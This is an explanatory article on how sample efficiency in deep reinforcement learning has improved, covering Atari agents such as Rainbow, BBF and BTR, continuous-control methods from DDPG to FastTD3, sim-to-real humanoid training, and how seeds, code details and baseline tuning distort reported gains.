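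This kind of research is growing. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks for developing and testing methods for discovering algorithms. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model evolves the learning algorithm, and the evolved versions beat the paper's own baseline by a median of 39.8 percent on 17 control tasks.

### The games that still resist

Neither EfficientZero nor BBF reaches the human reference in ten of the 26 games. In six of them, both agents stay below 30 percent:

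| Game | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Seaquest | 2% | 3% |
| Alien | 8% | 14% |
| Amidar | 8% | 14% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15% | 26% |
| H.E.R.O. | 28% | 23% |

Rewards are very rare in Private Eye. In Seaquest, even random play earns some points, but both agents scored about 1,100 to 1,200, far below the human reference score of 42,055.

Scores in other games depend heavily on the method. EfficientZero reached 306 percent in Asterix and BBF only 45, while in Kangaroo BBF reached 220 percent and EfficientZero 23. In Freeway, a player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. DreamerV3 scored zero, while IRIS beat the human reference. The new agent in *NASDAQ* averaged 13 points with a confidence interval from 0 to 25, probably because only some of its runs learned to cross.

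The benchmark's 26 games also exclude some of the hardest Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing. Schwarzer and colleagues found the 29 games outside the benchmark significantly harder for both BBF and DQN. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that such a low limit on play encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy, and doubt that an agent with no prior knowledge can learn some of the others in 100,000 actions. The human tester, like any adult, already knew what ladders, keys and enemies are for. MEME is the most sample-efficient agent known to have beaten the tester in all 57 games, and the game where it took longest to do so required 975 times as much play as the benchmark allows.

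## Which innovations made the combined Atari agents better?

The best Atari agents combine many changes to DQN, so a high score doesn't show which changes helped. The best-studied case is DeepMind's *Rainbow*. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six published changes to DQN at once, then ran an ablation, removing the changes one at a time to see how much the score fell.

### Six changes to DQN

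DQN calculates the target for each value estimate with an older copy of its network, the target network. Rainbow makes six changes:

- Double Q-learning reduces overestimates. The current network picks the best next action and the older copy scores it, so one network's error is less likely to inflate the target.
- Prioritized replay returns more often to stored steps where the network's last prediction was far off.
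- A dueling network estimates how good a situation is and, separately, how much better or worse each action is than average. It can learn that a situation is bad without trying every action in it.
- Multi-step learning puts the real rewards from several steps into each target, as BBF does. Rainbow uses three steps.
- Distributional learning predicts the probabilities of 51 possible total rewards, from −10 to 10, instead of only the average.
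- Noisy networks add random noise to the weights so that the agent tries different actions. The network can learn to ignore the noise in situations it knows well.

Hessel and colleagues trained Rainbow on 57 games for 200 million frames each, with the same settings for every game. Its median score matched DQN's best after 7 million frames, about 29 times fewer than DQN's full run, and ended at 223 percent, compared with 79 percent for DQN. Training time per frame differed by less than 20 percent between the agents, so Rainbow, unlike BBF, also reached DQN's level with over 20 times less compute. Rainbow's lead over agents with only one or two of the changes was smaller, and it needed 44 million frames to pass the best final score among them.

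### Removing one change at a time

The middle column of the table shows how much each change raised the median score in a simpler agent. The tests of prioritized replay and dueling networks started from an agent that already had double Q-learning. Some of these scores come from the papers that introduced the changes, so the settings were not identical.

| Change | Median when added to a simpler agent | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
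|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | 79% → 117% | Little difference |
| Prioritized replay | 117% → 140% | Large drop |
| Dueling network | 117% → 151% | No significant difference |
| Multi-step learning | No separate score | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | 79% → 164% | Third-largest drop |
| Noisy networks | 79% → 118% | Smaller drop |

Rainbow beat the versions without prioritized replay or multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games. The effects of the other components varied more by game. Removing noisy networks caused large drops in several games and small gains in others. The dueling network seemed to help in games where Rainbow was already far above the human reference and to hurt in some games where Rainbow was below it.

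Double Q-learning raised DQN's median score by 38 points but added little to Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues suggest that distributional learning was already countering the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to reduce. Rainbow's predictions can't exceed 10, but the actual total rewards often did, so the agent tended to underestimate them. If this is right, double Q-learning would matter more in a version of Rainbow with a wider range of predictions.

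### Why the removals don't divide the credit

Suppose an agent scores 80 with neither of two changes, 120 with only A, 160 with only B, and 170 with both. The total gain is 90 points, and the credit depends on the order:

| | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A first, then B | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Add B first, then A | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Remove each from the full agent | 10 | 50 | 60 |

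Suppose changes A and B overlap, so that either one can supply the same 30 points. Removing only one of them doesn't lose those points, so the ablation credits them to neither. The ablation overcounts when two changes work only together. If each is useless alone and the pair gains 50 points, removing either one loses all 50, so the ablation credits the two changes with a total of 100 points.

Averaging over both orders gives A 25 points and B 65, which add up correctly. But weighting the orders equally is a convention, and the average requires a score for every combination of changes, which means 64 combinations for six changes. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that testing Rainbow on 57 games, with five five-day runs per game, takes 34,200 GPU-hours. Testing all 64 combinations that way would take one GPU about 250 years.

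An ablation can help someone decide what to leave out of a finished agent, but it can't show how much of the progress since DQN came from each idea. The estimated ninefold reduction in compute from KataGo's six changes has the same weakness.

### Smaller tasks and a different optimizer

Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow experiment on tasks that need much less computation. Four were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five were miniature versions of Atari games on a 10×10 grid. They tested each change both by adding it to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow. The smaller tasks also let them do more runs. The control results were inconclusive with 10 runs per agent, so they used 100.

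Combining all six changes was again the best overall choice. Distributional learning was less reliable than on the full Atari games. Adding it to DQN could hurt performance, as in the miniature Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as in the miniature Seaquest. But agents seemed to need it to do well in a spacecraft-landing task.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also tested changes to the loss function, which determines how heavily a prediction error counts, and the optimizer, which uses errors to adjust the weights. Neither was among Rainbow's six changes. The original DQN used the RMSProp optimizer with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. On 60 Atari games, DQN did far better with squared error and a newer optimizer, Adam. But the Huber loss tended to be better with RMSProp, so the best loss depends on the optimizer. In the small tasks,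 DQN with squared error sometimes beat the full Rainbow.

Part of Rainbow's lead over the published DQN scores may come from its optimizer, Adam. The ablations couldn't detect this because every reduced version kept Adam. Tuning can also matter as much as a new idea. Plaat notes that double Q-learning gave about twice DQN's average score on 49 games with the same settings, and four times with tuned ones.

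### When practice is scarce

Rainbow trained on 200 million frames per game, while BBF trained on 400,000. Schwarzer and colleagues removed BBF's components one at a time, with 15 runs per game at both 2 and 8 learning updates per step. Resets and training BBF to predict its own future hidden states both mattered a great deal. Shrinking the weights helped more at 8 updates per step than at 2, which suggests it limits the overfitting caused by frequent updates.

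Some changes, such as the larger network, worked only in combination with others. SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on, did best at one or two times the standard layer width, while BBF kept improving up to four times that width. With the larger network, BBF needed a target network at every replay ratio, although several earlier agents for this benchmark had done without one. BBF's 15-layer network also beat DQN's three-layer design at every width, despite having fewer parameters.

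More updates per step improved BBF and SR-SPR by similar amounts, so BBF's interquartile mean (IQM) stayed about 45 percentage points above SR-SPR's at every replay ratio. When Schwarzer and colleagues repeated the component removals on 29 games they had not used during development, most components mattered even more.

They also dropped noisy networks, which made no significant difference to the score but would have multiplied the operations in each pass through the network by 2.5.

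### Beyond the Rainbow

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, returned to 200 million frames and added six newer changes to Rainbow. Their agent, BTR, has:

- the same 15-layer design as BBF, at half the width;
- a pooling layer that shrinks the output of the convolutional layers and cuts the number of parameters by 77 percent;
- spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input;
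- a newer form of distributional learning without fixed limits on the predicted total;
- Munchausen learning, which adjusts each reward according to how strongly the agent favoured the action it took, and makes double Q-learning unnecessary;
- 64 copies of the game running in parallel.

BTR reached an IQM of 740 percent on 60 games, compared with 190 percent for Rainbow, and matched or beat the human reference in 52 of them. It trained in under 12 hours per game on a desktop PC with an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. Clark and colleagues report a training time of 35 hours for Rainbow, which took about 10 days in 2017. By these figures, newer hardware and code made Rainbow about seven times faster, and BTR's design made training another three times faster.

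Training time also depends on the rest of the machine. BTR took 22 hours on a server with an A100 and 52 hours on an older desktop. The difference is mainly due to the processor, which has to run 64 games at once.

In ablations on five games, the larger network mattered most. It made BTR's IQM about 2.4 times as high, at 770 percent instead of roughly 320. Rainbow with the new network but none of BTR's other changes reached 630 percent, so those changes added 140 points once the network was in place. Without the network they may have added nothing, since Rainbow's published results on the five games give 358 percent. That comparison is rough because Rainbow trained with each lost life counting as the end of a game, which Clark and colleagues found can raise scores greatly.

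The five-game IQM also depends heavily on Double Dunk. BTR's 770 percent is the average of its three middle results, 445 percent in Name This Game, 477 in Battle Zone and 1,400 in Double Dunk, so Double Dunk accounts for 60 percent of the total. The human reference in that game is only three points above random play, so a small difference in points becomes a large percentage.

Two of BTR's six changes, the pooling layer and the parallel games, lowered its score. But training took more than four times as long without parallel games, so dropping both changes to raise the score would make BTR impractical on a desktop PC.

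### Which gains carried over

Multi-step learning has helped most consistently. It was one of the two most important parts of Rainbow, and BBF and BTR both use it. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching from 16 steps to one cut the IQM from 279 to 105 percent, the largest loss in that ablation. The best number of steps varies. Rainbow did best with three by the end of training, although five also worked well early on.

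Better networks also helped both BBF and BTR, but smaller design choices transferred less well between agents. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) tested three changes to the network of a different Q-learning agent on 57 games. One was GELU, a smooth alternative to the usual activation function (the simple formula a network applies to each layer's output). It gave the smallest gain of the three, though still a substantial one. In BTR, however, GELU drastically reduced performance in a preliminary test with a single run on each of three games.

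Double Q-learning added little to Rainbow, and BTR left it out. Double DQN, the usual version for deep networks, may also be a weak form of the idea, because it trains only one network and uses an older copy as the second, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions instead and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 games, but it also made fewer updates per step and wasn't compared with a combined agent like Rainbow.

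Prioritized replay was important in Rainbow, and it helped BTR in a quick test on one game. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) reduced the role of chance in choosing which stored steps to replay, and scores improved in 8 of 10 games. Prioritizing slows training, though. On the pole-balancing task, *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) reports that the agent learned in slightly fewer attempts but took about two minutes to train instead of 20 seconds. The slowdown matters less in Atari, where running the games and training the network take most of the time.

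Noisy networks helped Rainbow overall but did not help BBF. BTR kept them, but it scored 0 in Double Dunk with noise alone and 23 when it also took random actions during the first half of training.

Some gains depend on how much training the agent gets. Removing distributional learning from Rainbow made no difference for the first 40 million frames and hurt performance only later, so a shorter experiment would have shown no benefit from it. Raising the discount factor during training and shrinking the weights helped BBF but not BTR, although Clark and colleagues ran only a few quick tests on BTR and tried only a much weaker form of weight shrinking.

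The difference probably comes from how often each agent reuses its experience. BBF and BTR make almost the same number of learning updates, about 800,000, but BTR plays 500 times as many frames. BTR learns from each step about 4 times, compared with 256 for BBF, so it has much less opportunity to overfit and less need for techniques that prevent overfitting.

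## How much less practice do simulated robots need?

An Atari agent picks from a short list of joystick moves, but a robot has to choose how hard to turn each of its joints. Each choice can be any value within a range, so the robot can't compare its options one by one as DQN does. Researchers test methods for this problem, called continuous control, mostly on simulated robots. On a standard simulated humanoid, the practice needed to reach a fixed score fell about sevenfold between 2018 and 2021. Later methods learned to control bodies that are harder to move, largely by using bigger networks. But some of the methods that now train real humanoid robots use far more practice than before, because simulators make it easy to generate.

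### The simulated bodies

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. The research toolkit OpenAI Gym includes several MuJoCo robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward without falling. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists how many numbers each robot receives and how many joints it controls. Hopper, a single leg, receives 11 numbers describing its position and speed, and controls 3 joints. The four-legged Ant receives 27 numbers and controls 8 joints, and Humanoid receives 376 and controls 17. The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same simulator and scores each task from 0 to 1,000. Its tasks range from swinging up a pendulum (3 numbers and one joint) to making a dog run (223 numbers and 38 joints).

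An agent can learn from these numbers, called the state, or from images. Dorner notes that learning from the state is easier because the physics depends directly on it. The state of the Control Suite's two-legged Walker has 24 numbers, while a colour image 84 pixels square has more than 21,000. A single image also doesn't show how fast anything is moving. An agent that learns from images has to work out where the joints are before it can learn to move them.

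### From DDPG to SAC

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from 2015, adapted Q-learning to continuous actions by training two networks. The critic estimates the value of an action, as DQN's network does, and the actor chooses the action. Training adjusts the actor to choose actions with higher estimates, so the agent never has to search through every possible action.

This makes DDPG vulnerable to the critic's mistakes. Suppose three actions are all worth 10, but the critic values them at 8, 10 and 12. The actor learns to choose the third, and the critic then uses the inflated 12 to calculate its targets for earlier states, so the error spreads.

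TD3 (2018) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the training target. The target can then be slightly too low, but underestimates do less harm than overestimates because the actor avoids actions that the critics undervalue. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics. It adds small random changes to the action used in the target, so that an isolated overestimate has less effect.

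Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), also from 2018, uses twin critics and adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied:

target = r + γ [ min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy gives to the next action, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.1 earns 0.46. The agent therefore keeps trying different actions until one is clearly better. (With continuous actions, SAC uses probability densities, but the effect is the same.)

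### More learning from each step

SAC normally makes one learning update per step, and the next gains came from making more updates. PETS (2018) learned a model of the robot's physics and used it to plan. MBPO (2019) used a learned model to generate extra practice, and made 20 to 40 updates per step on a mix of real and generated experience.

Errors build up when a model predicts many steps ahead. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time gets 95 percent of five-step sequences right, but only 13 percent of 200-step sequences. MBPO therefore starts each generated sequence from a state the robot has visited and keeps the sequence short.

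*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent could learn as quickly without a model. Simply giving SAC 20 updates per step worked poorly on Ant and Humanoid, because the critics' errors fluctuated and varied greatly between actions. Uneven errors can change the actions' ranking and so mislead the actor, while an error that is the same for every action does little harm.

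REDQ trains ten critics and calculates each target from the lower estimate of two chosen at random. A proof for a simplified version shows that the average error in the target depends on how many critics are in the minimum, not on how many are in the ensemble. A larger ensemble makes the average of the critics less noisy. REDQ can therefore limit overestimation by taking the minimum of two critics and reduce noise by training ten.

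The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach a score of 5,000 on two Gym robots. The TD3 figures come from Lee and colleagues and are for a later version of the tasks. The other figures come from Chen and colleagues, except those for DroQ, a variant of REDQ that needs less computation.

| Method | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 (2018) | At most 1,000,000 (5,165 points by then) | More than 1,000,000 (3,942 points by then) |
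| SAC (2018) | 945,000 | 771,000 |
| MBPO (2019) | Probably more than 300,000 (4,199 points by then) | Between 150,000 and 300,000 |
| REDQ (2021) | 255,000 | 153,000 |
| DroQ (2021) | Slightly more than REDQ | About the same as REDQ |
| REDQ with learned features (2021) | 134,000 | 106,000 |

The last version adds a network that learns to predict what happens next and passes what it has learned to the agent as extra input. It needed about one-seventh as many steps as SAC on both robots. Gym's humanoid advances 0.015 seconds per step, so the practice it needed fell from about four hours of simulated movement to 34 minutes.

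These counts are approximate because learning curves are noisy. REDQ first reached 5,000 points on Humanoid after 255,000 steps, but its average at 300,000 steps was 4,674. MBPO may also have passed 5,000 briefly before 300,000 steps.

REDQ needed less practice than SAC but much more computation. It updates ten critics 20 times per step, while SAC updates two critics once. By the time each reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid, REDQ had made about 51 million critic updates and SAC about 1.9 million, with networks of the same size.

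*Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced DroQ to reduce this computation. DroQ uses two critics with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass, so one network gives slightly different estimates each time, much as several networks would. It also uses layer normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a fixed average and spread.

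On an older data-centre GPU, each step on Humanoid took 2.4 seconds with REDQ and about one second with DroQ. At those speeds, 255,000 steps would take REDQ seven days and DroQ three days. The same measurements imply that ordinary SAC, with one update per step, would finish its 945,000 steps in under a day. So up to 2021, the most sample-efficient methods took longer overall to train in a simulator.

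### Larger networks that stay stable

Enlarging the network can make a reinforcement learning agent worse, as it did with SR-SPR on Atari. Several methods from 2024 onwards made larger networks work by controlling the size of the numbers inside them:

- CrossQ applies batch normalization, which rescales values using averages over each batch of examples. It also drops the target network and makes few updates per step.
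- BRO enlarges SAC's critics and adds distributional learning, more optimistic exploration and periodic resets.
- SimBa rescales the inputs, applies layer normalization, and adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

SimbaV2, by Lee and colleagues, also rescales the network's weight vectors to length 1 after every update. If weights double in size, an update of the same size changes the network's behaviour only about half as much, so a network learns more slowly as its weights grow. In SimBa, the learning speeds of different layers became more different during training, while in SimbaV2 they stayed steady.

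SimbaV2 scales the outputs of its layers to length 1 as well. Doing this to the raw inputs would erase information, since the inputs [1, 0] and [2, 0] would both become [1, 0]. SimbaV2 therefore appends a constant to each input first. With a constant of 3, the two inputs become [1, 0, 3] and [2, 0, 3], which still point in different directions after scaling.

Lee and colleagues compared methods that learn from states on 57 tasks, after one million steps on each. The Gym scores are relative to TD3. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, a score of 1 means success. The Control Suite column covers only the seven dog and humanoid tasks, where the maximum score is 1.

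| Method | Updates per step | Gym (5 tasks) | Dog and humanoid (7) | HumanoidBench (14) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Up to 2 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| TD-MPC2 | Up to 2 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BRO | 2 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| SimBa | Up to 2 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| SimbaV2 | 2 | 1.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DreamerV3 | 8 or more | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
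| BRO | 10 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| SimBa | 8 or more | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SimbaV2 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

With only one update per step, SimbaV2 scored 0.85 overall, more than BRO did with ten updates. Its gain therefore comes from a better design rather than extra updates, although its networks are much larger than SAC's usual ones. When Lee and colleagues stopped scaling the inputs to length 1, the overall score at two updates per step fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

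SimbaV2's lead varies by benchmark. The five Gym tasks make up 9 percent of the tasks but provide over a third of its lead over SimBa at two updates per step, because Gym scores can go well above 1. On the dog and humanoid tasks, BRO, SimBa and SimbaV2 are too close to tell apart. The big improvement there came earlier, when the score rose from 0.14 with SAC to 0.69 with BRO.

The twin critics from TD3 have also become optional. SimbaV2 uses the lower of the two critics' estimates on Gym and HumanoidBench, where a fall can end the attempt, but not on the other two benchmarks.

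### Learning from images

D4PG (2018), an early agent that learned control from images, combined a DDPG-style agent with many parallel actors and needed a great deal of practice. Later methods needed less. PlaNet (2018) learned a compact model of how the scene changes and used it to plan. Dreamer (2019) trained an actor in such a model instead of planning at every step.

CURL and DrQ (both 2020) learned without a model that predicts the future. CURL trained its network to recognise that two different crops of an image show the same scene. DrQ shifted each image by a few pixels at random, so the agent couldn't rely on exact pixel positions. DrQ-v2 (2021) simplified DrQ and learned to make a humanoid walk from images alone.

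Dorner estimates that the sample efficiency of learning from images doubled about every five months, compared with every 11 months for learning from states. Part of the difference may be due to a low starting point, since he describes D4PG as a weak baseline.

DreamerV3 (2023) learns a world model that compresses what the agent sees into a set of categories and predicts how they change after each action. The actor and critic then learn from short sequences that the model generates. Earlier agents usually needed new settings for each kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with

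symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. This helps it use one set of settings for Atari, robot control and other games.

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 became the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch, without human demonstrations. Collecting diamonds takes a long series of tasks, such as gathering wood, making tools, and finding and smelting iron. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or nearly two months of play at normal speed, with blocks set to break faster than in the ordinary game.

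The developers also reported that DreamerV3 beat several specialised agents on control tasks, including DrQ-v2 on image-based ones. But in Lee and colleagues' comparison, it learned almost nothing on the dog and humanoid tasks in a million steps and scored below SAC overall. That comparison covers only robot control from states, so it doesn't test DreamerV3's strength, which is that it works on many kinds of task without retuning.

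TD-MPC2 (2023) also learns a compressed model, but without training it to reconstruct what the agent sees. Before each action, the agent tries out short sequences of actions in the model and picks the best. TD-MPC2 scored 0.89 on the 21 easier Control Suite tasks, the highest of all the methods, and did far better than DreamerV3 on the dog and humanoid.

### Better models in 2026

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) returned to MBPO's idea of generating extra practice. It argues that standard models fail when the same action can have different results. If a foot sometimes grips and sometimes slips, a model that predicts the average will predict a half slip, which may never happen. WIMLE's model takes a random number as an extra input, makes several predictions for each recorded step, and trains only the prediction closest to what happened. Different random numbers come to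 represent different outcomes.

WIMLE also trains several models and gives each generated step a weight of 1 / (σ + 1), where σ measures how much the models' predictions disagree. A step where all the predictions agree has a weight of 1, and a step with a σ of 3 has a weight of 0.25. The generated sequences are at most eight steps long.

WIMLE was tested on 40 tasks, including 14 from HumanoidBench. It succeeded on 8 of those 14, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO. On the Control Suite's humanoid running task, Aghabozorgi and colleagues report sample efficiency more than 50 percent higher than that of the next best method. This gain is clear but much smaller than the sevenfold gain between SAC and the best version of REDQ. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which appeared three months after WIMLE, proposes better planning objectives to improve sample efficiency.

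### Spending practice to save time

Robot developers often revise a reward function, retrain and test again, so they care more about how many hours a run takes than how many simulated steps it uses. Most have used PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, because it learns quickly when thousands of simulated robots practise at once.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, showed that TD3, which reuses old experience, can be faster still. They run 128 to 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel and make only 2 to 8 updates each time all the copies take a step, but each update uses 32,768 examples.

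| | SAC | REDQ | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 20 | 0.0005 to 0.06 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 256 | 32,768 |
| Average times the agent learns from each step | 256 | 5,120 | 16 to 2,048 |

FastTD3 solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100 GPU. Earlier agents failed to solve many of the benchmark's tasks in 48 hours. Seo and colleagues took most of those older results from the benchmark's own records, so differences in hardware may account for part of the speedup. Software engineering accounts for some of the rest, since lower-precision arithmetic and compiled code together made FastTD3 up to 70 percent faster.

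With more updates per step, FastTD3 needed fewer samples but took longer to train. It didn't need layer normalization or shortcut connections, and Seo and colleagues suggest this is because experience from thousands of parallel robots is varied enough to keep training stable. With its plentiful Atari practice, BTR similarly had less need than BBF for techniques that prevent overfitting.

That depends on the task, however. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that layer normalization did help when the agents had to control all of a humanoid's joints. With layer normalization, averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one, the opposite of the FastTD3 result without it.

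### From the simulator to a real robot

In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a four-legged robot to walk directly in the real world with about 20 minutes of practice, using SAC with many updates per step and regularization like DroQ's. Another Berkeley group did it in about an hour with Dreamer. The gains can therefore carry over to physical robots, though walking on four legs is much easier than walking on two.

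Developers train most humanoid robots entirely in simulation and then copy the finished policy to the robot. To prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and reality, they use domain randomization, which varies friction, the robot's mass and the delay before each action, and randomly pushes the robot.

In the 15-minute study, FastTD3 and a similar version of SAC called FastSAC learned to walk on rough ground with these disturbances in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090. PPO took longer and struggled when the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds. FastTD3 and FastSAC learned quickly because simulated practice was quick to generate and they reused it efficiently. The policies also worked on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, without any practice on the real robots, and a G1 completed a dance more than two minutes long.

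A high score in simulation doesn't guarantee a policy that works on a real robot. When FastTD3 was trained with a reward function designed for PPO, the simulated G1 moved its arms too abruptly for the policy to be used on a real robot, although PPO had learned a natural walk from the same rewards. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth walk, but PPO trained with those penalties walked too slowly. The same reward function can therefore produce a usable policy with one method and an unusable one with another, and counting the steps to a fixed score doesn't measure that difference.

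## How much of the reported progress in deep reinforcement learning is real?

Most of the gains reported so far for Atari and simulated robots come from researchers comparing their own new method with an older one. The new method may appear better because of lucky runs, better code, more careful tuning or a more generous scoring rule. Several groups have tested these problems separately and found that many small gains shrink or disappear under careful testing, while the largest are too big to explain this way.

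### One algorithm, different results

Each training run depends on a random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The seed affects the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, to train an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

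The two averages looked like results from different algorithms. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, so if the test's assumptions held, two groups from one algorithm would differ this much only about once in 600 tries. Either the split was very unlucky or the test underestimates how much runs vary. One split can't show how often this happens, but it shows that five runs per method can produce a convincing gain even when both groups use the same algorithm. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer.

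Henderson and colleagues also ran three published versions of TRPO with the same network size and settings. The table gives the average score over five runs, with standard errors:

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab, a research toolkit | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

A new method that scored 2,000 on HalfCheetah would look ten times better than TRPO or about equal to it, depending on which implementation of TRPO its developers compared it with.

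Which algorithm looks better also depends on which tasks a paper reports. DDPG was the best of four algorithms on HalfCheetah, with 5,037 points to TRPO's 1,255. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, TRPO scored 214 and DDPG 31.

### Improvements hidden in the code

PPO limits each policy update by clipping, while TRPO uses a slower calculation that keeps the average change below a fixed limit. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's higher scores.

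Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalizes the robot's observations and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without such changes, using at least 80 agents for each average:

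| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the code changes | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the code changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison, the last row against the first, gives PPO a lead of 501, 470 and 220 points on the three robots. When neither algorithm has the code changes, PPO's lead is −56, 99 and 88 points. When both have them, it is 242, 47 and −224. The code changes therefore account for 80 to 90 percent of the usual lead on Hopper, and TRPO outscores PPO on Humanoid when both algorithms have them.

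This comparison slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of code changes and added a change of their own, while PPO used the combination in its published code. They also had enough compute to test every combination of only four of the nine changes. Of those four, rescaling rewards, the choice of initial weights, and lowering the learning rate clearly mattered. PPO without clipping matched full PPO on Humanoid, but was 6 percent behind on Hopper and 13 percent behind on Walker2d.

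These gains are real in the sense that an agent with the code changes learns more from the same amount of practice. A measure of total progress, such as the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score, would correctly include them. But wrongly crediting them to clipping would have led researchers who wanted to build on PPO's success to copy the clipping instead of the code changes.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested more than 50 such choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They grouped related choices, picked settings at random within each group, and compared the best results for each choice. Their measure is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings.

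Some choices that papers rarely mention had large effects. Making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller at the start of training raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. Normalizing the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Other popular choices made little difference, including most penalties researchers add to keep a policy varied.

PPO's formula did better here than in Engstrom and colleagues' study. When all the methods ran in the same code, it beat the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. This shows that PPO's advantage over some other methods doesn't come only from its code. It doesn't settle whether PPO or TRPO is better, because TRPO was not one of the alternatives.

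The studies also disagree about details. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with the ReLU activation function, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found it the worst of those they tried. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that normalizing the value function's targets hurt performance on Walker2d, although a similar change had helped in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from another setting, which they had switched off. The best value for one setting often depends on the others, so advice from one study may not work in a different program.

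### Old methods with unsuitable settings

SimPLe outperformed Rainbow on Atari 100k after SimPLe's developers had tried to make the comparison fair by tuning Rainbow. But according to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, they varied only three settings, tested them only on Pong, and let each agent play up to a million steps, ten times the benchmark's limit. The version of Rainbow they selected stored 20,000 steps before it started learning and then made one update every four steps. Under the benchmark's limit, it did no learning during the first fifth of its steps.

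van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, changed three of Rainbow's settings. Their version started learning after 1,600 steps, made an update at every step, and used the real rewards from 20 steps in each target instead of three. These changes gave it about five times as many updates within the same 100,000 steps.

The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25 percent ahead after 100,000. It beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It learned from 3.2 million replayed examples, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million with its model. Two of the three researchers had helped develop Rainbow, so they knew it well, but they say they did not tune it exhaustively.

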